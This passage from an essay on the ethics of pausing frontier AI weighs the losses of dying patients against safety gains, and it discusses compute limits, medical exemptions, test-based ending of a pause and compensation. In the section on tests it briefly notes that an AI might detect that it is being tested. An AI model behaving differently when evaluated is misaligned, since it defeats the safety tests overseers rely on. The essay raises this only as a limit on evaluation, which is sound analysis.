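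Bostrom worries that governments could keep extending a supposedly brief pause until it amounted to a permanent ban. Some of the conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for ending their halt make this easy to imagine. Alignment researchers would need years of success and wide agreement that their methods work. Governments would need strong controls on misuse, and perhaps a single project that the whole world could monitor. Meeting these conditions could take decades, and a government that never wanted to restart could probably always find one that was not fully met.

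World leaders might also insist on solving other problems first, such as mass unemployment. But it is much harder to justify the patient's death to him on the grounds of protecting other people's jobs than on the grounds of protecting their lives.

Investors might also stop paying for the chips, data centres and researchers needed to build more capable AI if they came to think that governments would never allow it. AI development could then lose engineers and suppliers and become slow and expensive to restart, as nuclear construction does in countries that stop building reactors.

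But during a pause on more capable systems, companies could still sell today's models and find new uses for them, so investors would have a reason to stay. Researchers would still know what they had learned about building AI, and the rewards of restarting would remain. Scher and colleagues' proposal would let countries keep their AI chips, although destroying the chips would make cheating slower.

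Their treaty may be more likely to collapse than to last forever. They cite evidence that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two thirds each year. Unless governments also restricted research, people could eventually train dangerous models on ordinary computers. In Gan's model, too, growing computing power makes a pause harder to maintain. If investment fell sharply, cheating would be slower and the pause easier to maintain, but researchers would also have less computing power for safety work. The patient would then wait longer, and his neighbours would benefit less from the wait.

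An expiry date would reduce the risk of a permanent ban, because the pause would end unless governments agreed to extend it. But it might also end the pause before AI was safe enough. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk from AI but might not be enough, so they want an agreement that can last longer.

### Letting medicine continue

The simplest way to reduce the harm from a pause is to exempt AI that helps patients and isn't dangerous. The agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in November 2025 would partly do this. It would let people continue to use existing AI, so the clinics in Nairobi could keep the system that checks for medical errors. It also encourages narrow AI built for a particular purpose, such as self-driving cars.

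The rules for training a new model would depend on the total number of calculations used. Anyone could use fewer than 10²² without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and monitoring, and anything larger would be illegal. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

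Much medical AI would fit within these limits, but some might not. ESM3, a large protein model released in 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁴ calculations to train. A treaty could set a higher limit for models trained only on biological data. But those models could also help someone design a dangerous virus, and companies might try to pass off general models as medical ones. Inspectors would have to check what a model can do as well as what its developer calls it.

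An exemption is also unlikely to satisfy the patient by itself. Suppose medical AI might cure each of the ten in time during the five-year delay, and anyone it cured then had the same prospects as the ninety. The chance of a cure would have to be at least 72% to keep each of the ten from losing more than the 8.6 years that each healthy person gains. If even a successful launch of superintelligence had only a 50% chance of curing them in time, medical AI would need a 29% chance. Neither chance is realistic for someone with two years to live, but people with ten or 15 years left could gain much more from an exemption.

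The exemption would also become less valuable during a long pause if, as Barnett expects, medical progress comes to depend on general AI. A patient could fairly ask governments to review the exemption regularly.

### Ending a pause when tests are passed

Governments could end a pause when the AI passed certain tests, rather than on a date chosen in advance. Bostrom models this with a new system whose risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk, researchers run another test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

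The average risk starts at 50% and has fallen to 40% by the first test. Passing the test lowers the estimate to about 24%, and failing raises it to about 64%. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. This is better for the patient than a fixed delay chosen for the worst case, because he doesn't have to wait for safety work that turns out to be unnecessary.

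But these tests are much better for spotting terrible systems than for measuring moderate risks. In the hundred-person example, people need to know whether the risk is 10% or 4%. A system with a 4% risk would be only about ten times as likely to pass 36 tests in a row as one with a 10% risk. Real tests could be more informative, but they could also be less informative, especially if the AI could detect that it was being tested.

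Lifland agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but expects disputes over which models are too dangerous, because the science of risk assessment is undeveloped. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Compliance with such a limit is easier to check, but that check doesn't show when the danger has passed. A government that wants to promise patients an end to the pause needs good tests of whether models are safe, so it should fund work on them from the first day.

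### Compensating people who lose

Governments already compensate some people who lose from a policy that makes everyone else safer. The United States has paid people injured by routine vaccines since 1988, using a small tax on each dose. If a vaccine kills someone, the programme pays $250,000 to their estate.

Contractualists have a reason to care about such schemes because the principles they compare can include a duty to compensate. If healthy people could greatly ease the patient's last two years with little sacrifice, he could reasonably reject a principle that let them delay AI and give him nothing. He would have a weaker objection to one that allowed the delay but required them to help him.

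Robert Nozick, who was not a contractualist, reached a similar conclusion in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought a society could justifiably forbid people with epilepsy to drive if they might endanger others, but that the people made safer would have to compensate them for the disadvantage. A pause directly restricts only AI developers, but patients may lose far more from it.

Hansson argues that we may expose someone to a risk if doing so is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. A healthy person who loses from one safety rule can expect to gain from others over a lifetime. Someone with two years to live has little time for the gains and losses to even out, so a fair system would have to help them soon.

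*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees but doubts that liability is enough to keep companies careful. Liability wouldn't help the patient, because a company that slows down to make its AI safer is taking reasonable care. It also wouldn't help his neighbours after a failed launch, because nobody would be left to sue or to pay damages.

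Health aid could do much more good. The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated that the best charities can save a life for roughly $5,000. At that price, $10 billion a year, or about $7 from each person in the high-income countries, would save two million people annually, mostly young children. The cost per life would rise as charities ran out of cheap opportunities. Someone who adds up the interests of people alive now could weigh the lives saved against the deaths caused by a delay, and a prioritarian who looks at whole lives would give the children extra weight.

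The parent in extreme poverty could receive this compensation herself, as a bednet, a clinic or money. But rich countries could afford to give her these things whether or not they slowed AI, and many people think rich countries already owe her this help. Aid compensates her for a delay only if it goes beyond what she would have received anyway.

Saving her child does nothing for the dying patient, and a contractualist can't set it against his complaint. Compensation has to reach him while he is alive or, after his death, serve something he cared about. Governments could pay for excellent care at home, replace his income so that he could spend the time with his family, and support his children after he dies. They could also fund more trials for his disease and help him get unapproved drugs. All this could make his last two years much better, but it wouldn't be worth nearly as much as 52 years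 of life.

Some people would want governments to pay to preserve their bodies at very low temperatures, in the hope that superintelligence could revive them. Nobody has ever revived a person preserved this way, and it may be impossible. In the hundred-person example, revival after a successful launch would need about a 75% chance of working to reduce the patient's loss to 8.6 years, the amount each of his neighbours gains.
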